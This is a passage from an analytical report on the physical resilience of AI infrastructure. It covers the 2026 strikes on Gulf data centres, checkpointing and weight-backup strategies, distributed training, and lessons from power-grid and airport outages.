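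Amazon was still working on the other two UAE zones and gave no completion date. It promised updates on the UAE in the coming months and on Bahrain in early 2027. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reported no further progress in late October. Many customers had recovered within days, but nearly eight months after the first strike the sites had not.

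### Iran's aims and what remains unknown

Iran's Fars News Agency said the attack on the Bahrain site was meant "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work, according to Kahn. It is unclear how damaging a data centre would reveal what it was running. The statement makes more sense as a justification for treating the site as a military target, whether or not it was a lawful one. The American military uses AWS, including to run Anthropic's Claude for some intelligence work. Amazon declined to comment on Iran's claim, and it is not publicly known whether the strikes affected any military computing.

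Iran's later statements suggest that its aims went beyond a single investigation. In late March its Revolutionary Guard published a list of 18 companies it might target, including American technology firms and G42. In October the speaker of Iran's parliament warned governments and investors in the region against giving money, land or energy to AI companies that helped Iran's enemies.

The Revolutionary Guard also claimed on 21 July that cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's main data infrastructure in Bahrain. Nobody had independently verified the claim, according to Altawell (2026), *Iran’s IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*. By Amazon's account, its Bahrain region had been offline since April, so a July strike would have made little immediate difference to customers. It could still have destroyed equipment that Amazon hoped to repair.

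Amazon has not published a full list of damaged equipment or said how many customers lost data. It is also unclear how much of the damage came from the drones and how much from the water and failed cooling that followed. That breakdown would be especially useful to an operator deciding what to protect, because better drainage costs much less than missile defence.

### What the strikes imply for frontier training

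The damaged sites were cloud data centres, and there is no public evidence that any of them was training a frontier model. The American Security Project calls them "AI-capable", but a site can run AI software without being a frontier training cluster. Nobody has yet publicly confirmed a military attack on a frontier training cluster.

Some of what happened would very likely apply to a training cluster, which also needs power and cooling. Water from fire suppression can ruin its machines, and repair crews would face the same dangers in a war. A backup checkpoint stored in the same city also may not survive an attack on the whole region.

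A training cluster would probably be harder to replace than the AWS sites. Careem could move overnight because it needed only a modest amount of ordinary computing, which AWS had available elsewhere. A frontier training run needs a whole cluster of advanced chips, and according to the American Security Project, about 1% of data-centre space is still available. But a recent checkpoint stored in another country would preserve most of the training already done.

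The strikes are weak evidence of how likely such an attack is elsewhere, because the AWS sites were in countries that hosted American military bases and were within range of Iranian drones. A site in Texas is in far less danger from drones and cruise missiles, though it could still lose its transformer to sabotage or a storm. At a large site such as Abilene, which has eight buildings, damage to one building would not necessarily stop the others, unless they all depended on the same substation.

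The UAE is considering spreading its proposed 5-gigawatt AI campus across several places, according to EnterpriseAM. Tom's Hardware reports that officials have also hinted at building underground. Spreading the campus out would make it harder to destroy in one attack, but a training run across all its sites would depend on the fibre between them. Underground halls would protect the chips but would still need to get rid of heat and bring in power. Either change would probably reduce some risks considerably but make construction more expensive.

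### Comparing the published assessments

The main public assessments differ in what they examined and how.

| Report | Method | Main concern | Important limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Security Project, June 2026 | Desk research, with two cited interviews | Power, physical attacks and cyberattacks | No assessment of an individual site |
| Lee, September 2025 | More than 100 sources and five expert interviews | Cyberattacks, across six layers of security | Little on power cuts or air attacks |
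| Foreign Policy Research Institute | Desk research, pooling published estimates | Materials, transformers and military dependence | Inconsistent transformer delivery times |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation, August 2026 | Desk research | Links between AI, energy and communications | General weaknesses, without replacement times for most parts |
| RAND, 2024 | Literature and 32 experts | Theft of model weights | Deliberately excludes availability |

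None of these reports describes a site visit, although the answers to most of the useful questions about a training site depend on the site itself. Visitors could find out whether it has a spare transformer, whether the backup pumps start, and who has the keys at night. Published sources can show that transformers are scarce, but usually not whether a particular operator has one in storage.

Lee's report, which the New America think tank published six months before the strikes, shows how much the choice of method can matter. Lee consulted experts in cybersecurity, AI hardware and policy, and produced a detailed account of hacking, stolen weights and compromised parts. She also warned about building AI data centres in the UAE because China might gain access to them, but military attack was not among her main concerns. Her six layers of security include physical access and geopolitics, so the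 framework could cover a drone strike, but it doesn't help much in estimating the damage.

The Foreign Policy Research Institute comes closer to addressing recovery. It recommends a national reserve of important grid components and military exercises that simulate the loss of data centres, both of which concern how long an outage would last. But it focuses mainly on the American military's dependence on commercial computing, so it does not distinguish sites that train models from sites that run them for soldiers.

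The American Security Project's report has the broadest coverage and the advantage of being written after the strikes, but some of its numbers warrant caution. It cites a commercial guide to data-centre costs for its estimate that the United States needs another $2 billion of cyber and physical defences by 2030. It also reports that 79% of the data-centre markets tracked by the analytics firm First Street face acute climate risks, but the title of the press release it cites refers to 79% of global capacity, not of markets.

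These reports disagree about the current legal status of data centres. Lee writes that the 2024 national security memorandum designated them as a critical part of American infrastructure, while the American Security Project says they have no designation under it. Lee is probably emphasizing that existing sectors partly cover data centres, while the American Security Project is emphasizing that they have no sector of their own.

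These groups might also be expected to stress the danger, since the American Security Project and Americans for Responsible Innovation both want a new designation and the Foreign Policy Research Institute wants the government to support domestic manufacturing. This doesn't make their evidence wrong. The reports are most convincing where they agree even though the groups behind them want different things, as three of the reports do about transformers.

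### Whether governments have assessed training sites

None of these reports describes a published government assessment of a frontier training site. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to create a CISA task force to audit the physical, cyber and staff security of AI data centres, which suggests the group knows of no such audit under way. Zachary Kallenborn, a King's College London researcher who has studied globally important infrastructure, told Kahn that after many conversations with senior officials he had found that "basically no one is thinking about these risks in a systematic way".

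Governments may have done more than they have made public. The 2024 American order on the AI supply chain could have produced a classified assessment that covered training sites. The Australian and Chinese testing requirements could apply to a site that officials had secretly designated.

The United States briefly had a more specific requirement. In January 2025, President Biden ordered companies that wanted to build AI data centres on federal land to submit security proposals, but President Trump revoked the order that July, according to Lee. Trump's AI Action Plan calls for high-security standards for data centres that serve the military and intelligence agencies. The American Security Project found in June 2026 that the government had not yet produced those standards.

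According to the same report, the 2026 defence authorization act requires the Pentagon to study, by December 2026, how to deter cyberattacks on defence data systems and the infrastructure that supports them. The study could cover commercial data centres that the military uses. But it only concerns deterring cyberattacks, so the Pentagon could complete it without assessing how long a training site would take to recover from a fire.

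## Restoring weights and training after a loss

How long a developer takes to recover depends mostly on what it has lost. When a chip fails, the training run usually restarts within minutes. When a weight store burns down, the developer needs another copy of the weights or has to train the model again. When a whole cluster is destroyed, the developer needs tens of thousands of chips from somewhere else. Companies recover from chip failures many times a day and publish how they do it. There is much less evidence about lost weights and destroyed clusters, and most of it comes from ordinary government and cloud data centres.

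### Resuming a run after a part fails

Saving checkpoints too often wastes time on saving, and saving too rarely wastes the work done since the last save. Suppose each save stops training for δ minutes, the software saves every *T* minutes, and failures come every *M* minutes on average. Saving then takes up a fraction δ/*T* of the time. The average failure comes halfway between two saves and destroys *T*/2 minutes of work, so repeated work takes up *T*/(2*M*). The total loss is:

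δ/*T* + *T*/(2*M*)

This is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives a rule known as Young's approximation:

*T* = √(2 × δ × *M*)

Meta's 2024 Llama 3 run stopped unexpectedly about every 3.1 hours (186 minutes). Assuming each save stopped training for one minute, the best interval between saves would be √(2 × 1 × 186), or about 19 minutes. Saving and repeating lost work would each take about 5% of the time, for a total loss of about 10%.

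That total excludes restarts, which would use another 5% if each took ten minutes. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that more than 90% of the time was spent on useful training, so Meta's saves or restarts must have been faster than assumed here. A ten-second save, for example, would cut the loss from saving and repeated work to about 4%.

Developers still use the rule. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), which describes the trillion-parameter model Ling-1T, derives the same formula and sets the checkpoint interval at 48 minutes. *Leto* (2026), which describes a system that resumes training on the surviving hardware, counts only the failures that require loading a checkpoint. If the software could recover from three quarters of failures without loading a checkpoint, *M* would be four times as long. In the Llama 3 example, the interval would double to about 39 minutes and the loss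 would halve.

Young's approximation assumes that failures are equally likely at any moment. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) checked this on a 504-GPU training project. Across 23 abnormal stops, the average loss was 0.98 hours, close to half of the 2.2 hours between saves in one phase of training. But that average includes stops by operators, who often ended a run just after a save and lost three to six minutes. Unexpected failures could erase two or three hours of training. The larger figure is better for emergency planning because a fire, unlike a planned stop, can't be timed to follow a save.

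Larger clusters fail more often and take longer to restart. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta expects a failure every 18 minutes when training on 100,000 GPUs. Restarting everything takes up to ten minutes, which can leave only eight minutes of training out of every 18.

One solution divides the cluster into replicas, each with thousands of GPUs and a complete copy of the model. When a GPU fails, only its replica restarts. That replica fetches the current state directly from healthy GPUs while the others keep training, and it contributes nothing to the step in which it catches up. After that step, all the replicas have the same weights again. This cuts the stall after a failure from ten minutes to three.

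| Training run | Chips | Share of time spent on useful training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 2024 | About 16,000 GPUs | Over 90% |
| ByteDance, 2025 | 9,600 GPUs | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5, 2025 | Several groups of 8,960 Google chips | 93% |
| Meta's older method, 2026 | About 100,000 GPUs | 44% |
| Meta's replica method, 2026 | About 100,000 GPUs | 80% |

The companies may measure useful time slightly differently. The 44% may also be too pessimistic. Salpekar and colleagues found 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day on a cluster of about 32,000 GPUs. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, with eight to a server, would have one failure every 50 minutes, and even with the older method it would spend 80% of its time training. The team measured recovery times on 98,000 GPUs but tested the effect on model quality on only 256.

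ByteDance saves a checkpoint at every training step, far more often than Young's approximation would suggest for a one-minute save, because each save takes so little time. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that these saves add less than 0.9% to the running time. The software stores each backup on machines that a single expected fault would not disable along with the original. Google's first Gemini models similarly recovered from spare copies in memory, according to *Gemini* (2023). *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes software that drops a failed group of chips and continues at about 97% of full speed, losing tens of seconds instead of the ten minutes or more that a restart had taken. The 93% in the table comes from *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026).

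Fast recovery can also reload a model that is already damaged. Faulty chips sometimes produce wrong numbers without reporting an error. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from such numerical problems to seven machines, and some of the investigations took days. In one case, 32 parameters out of two trillion had jumped to enormous values. If engineers need three days to notice such a fault and the software keeps only the last day's checkpoints, every checkpoint may be bad. Keeping hourly checkpoints for three days would take about 1,000 TB for a trillion-parameter run, so a developer might keep hourly ones for a day and daily ones for longer.

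Most of these fast copies are in the same cluster as the original, so the developer also needs a checkpoint elsewhere. Young's approximation is a poor guide to how often to send one. Suppose a disaster destroys the site once every 50 years on average and each off-site copy stops training for one minute. The formula gives an interval of about five days, so a disaster would destroy an average of two and a half days of work, worth about $53 million at Abilene. But software can send the copy while training continues, so the developer can send one every hour and lose little more than an hour's work.

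### How many copies of the weights to keep

Extra copies of the weights guard against loss but add to the risk of theft, so a developer must decide how many to keep. The table uses invented numbers, giving each copy a 10% chance of destruction and a 2% chance of theft each year, independently of the others.

| Copies | Chance of losing every copy | Chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% |
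| 2 | 1% | 4% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.9% |

The second copy lowers the chance of total loss by nine percentage points and raises the chance of theft by about two points. The third lowers the chance of loss by only another 0.9 points and raises the chance of theft by about the same amount as the second. A third copy is therefore worth having only if losing the model would be more than twice as bad as having it stolen. That seems unlikely for most developers, because they can retrain a lost model but can't undo a theft.

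The independence assumption is doing a lot of work here. A developer with one copy in the UAE and another in Bahrain could have lost both to Iran's strikes in March 2026. Suppose there is also a 1% chance each year of an event that destroys all three copies together. The chance of total loss becomes:

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 1.1%

That is eleven times the figure in the table. Adding a fourth copy in the same region would barely reduce it, but moving one of the three existing copies to another continent would reduce it much more.

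Dependence between the copies has the opposite effect on theft. If one administrator's password is the only way into all three copies, the chance of theft stays at 2%. But anyone with that password could also delete all three, so the developer should keep at least one copy that nobody can erase over a network, such as an encrypted drive in a vault.

### Copies abroad

Ukraine and Estonia have protected state data by keeping copies in other countries. In February 2022, about a week before Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's parliament changed the law to let government agencies store data on cloud servers abroad. The agencies moved important records out of the country during the first months of the war. If parliament had acted a few weeks later, officials might have had to choose between breaking the law and leaving the records within range of Russian missiles. An AI developer in a similar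 position would want to settle the export rules, the contract and the security of the receiving site beforehand.

As a peacetime precaution, Estonia keeps copies of important state databases at a data centre in Luxembourg, which it calls a data embassy. Under a 2017 agreement between the two countries, the Luxembourg authorities cannot enter Estonia's part of the site without its permission, much as with an ordinary embassy. This protects the data from searches by the host state, but not from hackers. A private developer couldn't sign such a treaty, but its government could sign one covering the developer's weights.

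Neither case shows that sending frontier weights abroad would be wise. Losing land or tax records could cripple a state, and it couldn't recreate them by spending a few hundred million dollars on computing. Frontier weights are easier to replace and probably more useful to a thief, so a developer has less reason to keep a copy abroad than Ukraine did.

### Encrypted copies and divided keys

Encryption lets a developer keep many copies of the weights with less risk of theft, because a thief can't use an encrypted copy without the key. But if the developer loses the only key, every copy becomes unusable, and a thief who steals the key needs just one copy to get the weights. A common remedy is to divide the key into shares held by different custodians, so that any two of three, for example, can rebuild the key, but a single share reveals nothing about it.

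The simplest version uses a straight line. Suppose the key is the number 7. The developer picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line *y* = 7 + 3*x*. The three custodians receive the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two of these points determine the line, which crosses the vertical axis at 7. A custodian with only one point learns nothing about the key, because a line through that point could cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use very large numbers and a kind of arithmetic that wraps around like a clock. Systems that require more than two custodians to cooperate use a curve instead of a line.

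Suppose each share has the same invented odds as the copies above, a 10% chance of loss and a 2% chance of theft:

| Arrangement | Chance of losing the key | Chance of someone stealing it |
|---|---|---|
| One undivided key | 10% | 2% |
| Any two of three shares | 2.8% | 0.12% |
| Any three of five shares | 0.86% | 0.008% |
| Any two of five shares | 0.05% | 0.38% |

With three encrypted copies and a key that needs two of three shares, the chance of losing the model is about 2.9% a year. Nearly all of that risk comes from losing the key, since the chance of losing all three files is only 0.1%, so buying more storage would barely reduce it. Splitting the key into five shares, any two of which can recover it, lowers the total chance of loss to about 0.15%. This is close to the chance of loss with three unencrypted copies, but the chance of theft is far lower than with those copies.

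The custodians may not be independent either, since they may work in the same building or all be on the same flight. Dividing the key also protects only the stored backups, and a thief may steal the weights from the inference servers instead.

Keys are an even greater problem over decades. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. The promise was about retiring old models, and the reasons for it included future research and the models' possible interests. It rules out deliberate deletion but doesn't provide a recovery plan. Someone would still have to keep the copies readable and replace custodians who leave or die. The promise would also lapse if the company ceased to exist, when the files might be most at risk.

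### What South Korea's backups could not do

On 26 September 2025, workers in Daejeon were moving lithium-ion batteries from a government server room to the basement to separate them from the computers. One battery sparked and the room burned out. All 709 government systems at the site stopped, according to *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), a report by South Korea's national AI strategy committee (국가인공지능전략위원회). The fire had directly damaged only 96 of them.

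One of the 96 systems was G-Drive, which stored 858 TB of officials' work files. Asia Business Daily's *858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost in Fire* reports a ministry official's explanation that the government had not backed up G-Drive, unlike other systems, because its storage was large but slow. About 191,000 officials in 74 agencies reportedly lost all the files they had saved there. An AI developer could not give size as a reason for not backing up a model, since 858 TB could hold more than 400 copies of a trillion-parameter model's weights.

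TechRadar's *South Korean government learns it needs a backup the hard way* reports that the other 95 damaged systems had backups. But Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* reports that none of the 96 had server disaster recovery, meaning standby machines that could take over. If both are right, the government had saved most of the data but had no standby machines to run the systems on.

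Officials restored the most important systems first. After a week they had recovered 17% of the systems then known to be affected. Asia Business Daily reported that all 40 top-priority systems were back by 31 October, five weeks after the fire. The last of the affected systems returned on 30 December, after 95 days, and some of them had to move to another centre in Daegu. The systems ran on ordinary servers, which are far easier to buy or borrow than a frontier training cluster.

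### Finding another cluster

A developer's own sites are the easiest place to find replacement computing capacity, because they already have compatible software and staff who know it, but the developer has to set aside other work to use them. Spare capacity within a site is much smaller. For example, a full group of Google's Ironwood chips has 144 blocks, so running four large jobs of 32 blocks each leaves 16 blocks, or 11%, as substitutes. That is plenty for routine failures but far too little to replace another site.

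The replacement cluster need not be as big as the original. A run with 60 days left would take 120 days on a cluster half the size, so waiting for a full-sized one would be faster only if it were available within 60 days. Building a new cluster would take far longer, since even the first building at Abilene took about 16 months. Moving a large job also affects the local grid. Meta found that power demand could jump or drop by tens of megawatts when the whole Llama 3 job started or stopped, so the utility may need to approve the move.

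A rival may have enough chips, but the developer would have to put its unfinished model and some of its best methods on the rival's machines. Anthropic already uses its competitor SpaceXAI's chips at Colossus 2, so such arrangements are commercially possible. In an emergency, though, the rival would have to interrupt its own work. Abilene's hardware costs about $650 million a month if its price is spread over four years, and a company giving up a month of its own training would presumably ask for much more. The developer might also be unable to use the machines quickly, since software written for Nvidia's chips needs changes before it can run well on Google's.

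Rivals could agree beforehand on prices and security for renting each other computing capacity after a loss, as a kind of mutual insurance, or a government might order a rival to help. Renting on the open market is less promising. The American Security Project says demand for AI computing exceeds supply, and that about 60% of the American data-centre capacity planned for 2027 had stalled by May 2026.

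A government could also keep a national reserve. One idle cluster the size of the one in Abilene would cost about $7.8 billion a year, before electricity and staff. If it backed up ten sites, each with a 1% chance of destruction per year, the country would need it about once a decade. Each use would then cost about $78 billion, more than twice the price of rebuilding the lost cluster. The chips would also become outdated while they sat idle.

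Keeping the chips busy with work that can stop at short notice would be much cheaper than leaving them idle. If the government paid for a 10% discount to users who accepted this condition, the cost would fall to $780 million a year. Scientific computing and some AI research could tolerate such interruptions. Even so, the case for taxpayers insuring a site that only trains one company's models seems weak, since the company bears most of the loss. The case is stronger for a reserve that would run models for hospitals or the military after a disaster and might help with training if it had spare capacity.

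The American Security Project favours a network of standby data centres, some of them hundreds of miles apart. It estimates that the United States needs at least $500 billion more investment in AI computing by 2030 than currently projected, enough to pay for about 16 sites like Abilene. The estimate covers the general shortage of computing as well as resilience, so it is not the cost of a reserve alone. New capacity would add little resilience if companies immediately filled it with ordinary work.

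### Training across several sites

A developer can avoid much of the search for a replacement by spreading a run over several sites from the start. Losing one site would then slow the run without ending it. Google trained both Gemini Ultra and Gemini 2.5 across multiple data centres, but the sites had to exchange results at every step, which requires fast links. Meta's 100,000-GPU cluster spans several buildings and keeps each copy of the model within one building, so a training run might survive the loss of a building. But the buildings are close together, so a flood or a regional blackout could affect them all.

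Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, describe a looser method from Google. It works like this:

1. Each group of chips, called a learner, trains its own copy of the model on its own share of the data.
2. At every step, the learners send one piece of their copy to a central program, the syncer. With 24 pieces, the whole model goes through in 24 steps.
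3. The syncer compares each learner's piece with the last shared version and combines the changes, giving more weight to learners that have processed more data. A missing learner gets a weight of zero.
4. The syncer sends the updated piece back, and the learners keep training in the meantime.

The syncer can proceed with a single learner, though it waits briefly for others if there is time. A learner that has been away for a long time copies the current state from another learner and then rejoins.

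The researchers simulated clusters in which each chip failed once a year on average. The table gives the share of total computing capacity that did useful work:

| Learners | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (conventional training) | 88% | 58% | 40% |
| 8 | 98% | 88% | 80% |
| 16 | 99% | 93% | 86% |

The conventional runs in the table could already drop failed groups of chips and continue, so separate learners offer a modest advantage at 150,000 chips and a large one only on clusters several times bigger.

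These figures describe many small failures rather than a single large one, such as a missile strike. But the researchers also removed whole learners during training, and the run continued. If eight equal sites each hosted one learner and one site burned down, the rest would have seven eighths of the original capacity, so a run with 70 days left would take 80 days to finish.

The main doubt is whether this works for frontier models. The physical experiments used thousands of chips, and the paper's models had up to nine billion parameters. Their scores were about the same as with conventional training. Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, reports a 12-billion-parameter model trained across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. A trillion-parameter model is more than 80 times larger. If each step took 20 seconds, as at Meta, and each parameter took 2 bytes, every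 site would have to send:

16 × 10¹² bits ÷ (24 × 20 seconds) ≈ 33 gigabits per second

It would have to receive the same amount. The links in the test could not carry nearly that much, but one 100-gigabit link could. Bandwidth therefore seems less of an obstacle than the lack of evidence about model quality at that size.

The method could also help a developer that has already lost a cluster use spare capacity at other sites. In a test with a small model, the researchers doubled the number of learners for part of the run and finished in 75% of the usual time. With extra chips, the conventional method took slightly longer than it had without them. Learners can run on different generations of chips, so a developer could also use older machines.

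Spreading a training run across sites creates new risks and constraints. The syncer needs protection and a backup at another location, because it holds the shared version of the model. Every site also has a complete copy of the weights. With the invented 2% annual chance of theft per copy, eight sites would have a 15% chance of at least one theft each year. The draft SL5 standard confines each enclave to a single building, so a developer may be unable to combine the strictest security with training across distant sites.

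Distributed training also makes a run harder to find and to stop. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large training run, so inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres. In Google's design, learners do not wait for the syncer or each other. Officials therefore could not halt a dangerous run by shutting down the syncer alone, because each site could go on training its own copy.

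## How power grids and transport plan for emergencies, and where AI differs

Grid operators plan for something large to fail without warning. A grid stores very little electricity, so supply must match demand from second to second. Operators judge the balance from the grid's frequency, the number of cycles the alternating current completes each second, which should be 60 in North America and 50 in Europe. Frequency falls when a power station fails and rises when a large customer disconnects. If it moves too far, other equipment disconnects to avoid damage, and a single fault can spread across a region.

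### The grid's main tools

Under the basic planning rule, which engineers call N-1, the grid must keep working after losing any one large element, such as a power station, line or transformer. If three lines feed a town and each can carry 100 MW, the town can safely use only 200 MW, because any two lines must be able to carry the full load if the third fails. The earlier calculation of spare capacity at AI sites follows the same rule.

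Operators also keep some power stations in reserve, either running below full output or able to start within minutes. If the largest station on a grid supplies 1,500 MW, the operator needs at least 1,500 MW in reserve to replace it.

When reserves run out, operators have to cut demand. In North America they follow a mandatory standard from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-06* quotes at length. The usual order is:

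1. Bring every available power station online.
2. Cut the customers who have agreed to it beforehand, and ask the public to use less.
3. Declare the highest alert, level 3, and disconnect customers who never agreed to be cut.

The last step is load shedding, or cutting power to some customers. Operators can skip straight to it if the emergency moves too quickly for the earlier steps, and automatic switches also disconnect blocks of customers when the frequency or voltage drops too low. Cutting off some customers for an hour is much better than losing the whole grid, which is slow to restart.

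Restarting a power grid after a total blackout is slow because most power stations need electricity to run their own pumps and fans. Operators begin with the few stations that can start unaided, a procedure called a black start. They use these stations to power up a line to the next station, then reconnect customers in small blocks so that supply and demand stay matched. If a neighbouring grid is still working, operators can also draw power from it to restart their own.

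Large transformers can take years to replace, so utilities have good reason to share spares. Suppose, for illustration, that ten utilities each have a 5% chance of losing a transformer before a new one could arrive. If each bought its own spare, at least nine of the ten would probably sit unused. The chance that a shared pool of two would be enough is:

0.95¹⁰ + 10 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹ + 45 × 0.05² × 0.95⁸ ≈ 99%

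Sharing spare power transformers works only if they are compatible, and it works much less well if one storm or attack destroys several transformers. AI companies could pool spare chips in the same way, but chips go out of date much faster.

### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. Forty-nine specialists investigated, and ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, published their findings as the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026). The report found that the blackout was Europe's most severe in over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage.

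Voltage is roughly comparable to pressure in a water pipe. It tends to rise when power lines carry little load. Some generators hold it down, as do devices called shunt reactors. That morning, operators had successfully damped unstable swings in the grid, but their measures left the lines more lightly loaded and the voltage higher. Then generators in Spain began to disconnect:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
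| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of generation disconnects in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnects across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | The Iberian grid falls out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

Many of these generators had been helping to keep the voltage down, so each one that disconnected raised it further and caused more to disconnect. Shunt reactors also lower voltage, and Spain was using only about 58% of their capacity at 12:32. But engineers had to switch the rest on by hand, and the collapse took 24 seconds.

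Automatic load shedding worked in both countries but could not stop the blackout. Disconnecting customers helps a grid that is short of power, but it also reduces the load on the lines, which raises the voltage. The panel recommended updating these emergency systems to handle fast voltage changes.

The French grid was still working, apart from a small area near the border that lost power very briefly, so the peninsula could use power from France to restart. The panel still made recommendations on black starts. According to Digital Substation, a trade publication, these include mandatory tests every three years, or sooner if a station changes its voltage controls or protection systems.

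### Heathrow's closure in March 2025

Transport planners have an advantage over grid operators because traffic can often wait or take another route. A plane can land at a different airport, and a freight train can sit in a siding overnight. When a route fails, managers can close it in an orderly way, divert traffic, and give the remaining capacity to the most urgent journeys.

Heathrow needed all of this after a fire at the North Hyde substation in west London. According to the *North Hyde Review Final Report* (2025) by NESO, Britain's electricity system operator, one of the substation's three large transformers caught fire at 23:21 on 20 March. The substation was designed to withstand the loss of one large element, so a standby transformer took over automatically and nobody lost power.

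However, the burning transformer stood next to another, with no fire barrier between them. After 28 minutes the damage caused the second one to switch off, and the standby switched off too because both used the same circuit. More than 71,000 customers lost power. The fire's most likely cause was moisture in a part whose oil had tested badly in July 2018. Under the owner's guidance, such a reading meant an imminent fault, but nobody acted on it.

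Heathrow had three independent supply points, and two were still working. But its internal network did not normally connect them, and switching everything over by hand took 10 to 12 hours. The airport's managers knew this and thought the loss of a supply point unlikely. NESO found no evidence that they had ever rehearsed it. Spare capacity that takes half a day to connect is of little use in an emergency, and a developer that has never tested its second training cluster could have the same problem.

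The airport closed at 01:11. Generators had started automatically to power the runways and essential safety systems, so aircraft could still land safely while parts of the terminals were dark. All the terminals had power again by 10:56. After safety checks, the airport first reopened for a limited number of flights to bring stranded people home and move aircraft to where airlines needed them.

The outage lasted about 11 hours, but according to the UK government's *NESO’s North Hyde report*, its effects on aviation lasted for days. IET's *Heathrow blackout traced to long-standing unaddressed substation fault* reports more than 1,300 cancelled flights. After a training run stops, there are no displaced passengers or aircraft to move back into place. If Abilene lost power for 11 hours, its idle chips would cost about $10 million, and the developer would also have to repeat any work since the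 last checkpoint.

### AI sites compared with both

The table lists inference separately because people use it directly, as they do electricity. The entries for AI are judgements based on the evidence in earlier sections.

| | Power grid | Transport | Training | Weight stores | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How soon does an outage hurt the public? | Seconds to hours | Minutes to days | Months, if at all | Only when no usable copy is left | Minutes to hours, if essential users have no fallback |
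| Can the service wait? | Mostly no | Partly | Yes | Usually | Partly |
| Are there substitutes? | Few, mainly backup generators | Often other routes | Other clusters, but they are scarce | Any intact copy | Other sites or rival models |
| Can loss be irreversible without an outage? | Rarely | Rarely | Yes, if someone steals a checkpoint | Yes, through theft | Yes, because the servers hold weights |
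| How concentrated is ownership? | Local monopolies, usually regulated | Many operators, but few major hubs | A handful of developers and their hosts | The same companies | Few developers, more hosts |
| How fast do the assets age? | Decades | Decades | A few years | Months to years | A few years |
| Who can assess them? | Operators and regulators | Operators and regulators | Mainly developers and suppliers | Mainly developers | Developers, with help from users |

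Training is unusual because interrupting it is extremely expensive for its owner but almost harmless to everyone else. Weight stores differ from grids and airports because theft can do lasting harm without interrupting anything.

The transformer that burned at North Hyde entered service in 1968. Before the fire, its owner had scored it 12.7 on a scale where 100 means it should be replaced. The score excluded the type of part that failed, because engineers can replace that part separately. Still, a utility can study a transformer over decades and learn from hundreds of similar ones. A two-year inspection of a training cluster would end when its chips were perhaps halfway through their useful lives.

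Regulators also know much more about power stations than about AI sites. NERC certifies the organizations that balance the grid, checking their tools, training and procedures. But even grid experts may not know what happens inside a customer's site. NESO and the two companies that supplied Heathrow told the review that they had not known how losing one supply point would affect the airport, and they had no legal duty to find out.

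### Is AI like energy?

The common comparison between AI and electricity works quite well for inference. Operators have to produce answers on demand and can't store much output beforehand, so they need spare capacity for busy periods. In a shortage, they can serve hospitals before less urgent users. Public bodies are also giving AI increasingly important work. The American Security Project counts more than 440 government uses in which a model's output is a main basis for decisions with significant effects on citizens or national security. That count doesn't measure how many of the agencies could go back to older methods for a day during an outage.

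But electricity is the same whichever power station it comes from, while two AI models can give different answers, so a hospital would need to test a replacement model before relying on it. It could, however, test two models in advance and have contracts with both developers, whereas most buildings have only one electricity network to choose from.

Faults are also much easier to detect in electricity than in an AI model. Grid operators can measure frequency to a thousandth of a cycle per second, and customers notice a blackout at once. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that a generative model's outputs vary with context, which makes degradation difficult to identify from how the model functions. An AI company's customers might therefore use a tampered model for weeks without noticing.

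The comparison also exaggerates how quickly an AI failure would spread between sites. Spanish generators affected each other within seconds because they shared a grid. Two data centres running the same model have no such physical connection unless they share a power supply or network. A faulty software update could still affect both.

The comparison with energy is misleading for training, because a training run is closer to building a power station than to operating one. If a half-built power station burns down, nobody loses power at the time, but the region may be short of it three years later. That risk is a reason to help the owner rebuild, but a poor reason to give the building site priority over homes during a blackout.

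### Training sites as loads to cut

In a power shortage, grid operators may want a large training site to shut down. Texas put this into law in 2025 with Senate Bill 6. The Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) cites a forecast by ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, that demand would grow by 130 to 150 gigawatts by 2030. The previous year's peak was only 86 gigawatts. Such forecasts may include projects that never get built, but even a third of that growth would be hard to manage.

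Under the law, data centres and other large, non-critical customers on the ERCOT transmission grid must accept power cuts when operators shed load, according to Utility Dive. The law firm Bracewell (2025) says the rule covers large customers connected after 31 December 2025 but exempts "critical load industrial customers" and "critical natural gas facilities". Counsel Stack's *Large Load Demand Management Service* (2026) quotes the requirement to install any necessary equipment before the customer connects, so that it is in place before an emergency.

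Before that point, another provision in the Texas Legislature's text lets ERCOT have the local utility order a large customer to run its backup generators or reduce its demand, once ERCOT has used nearly all the services it can buy on the market. There is also a voluntary programme for customers that use 75 MW or more.

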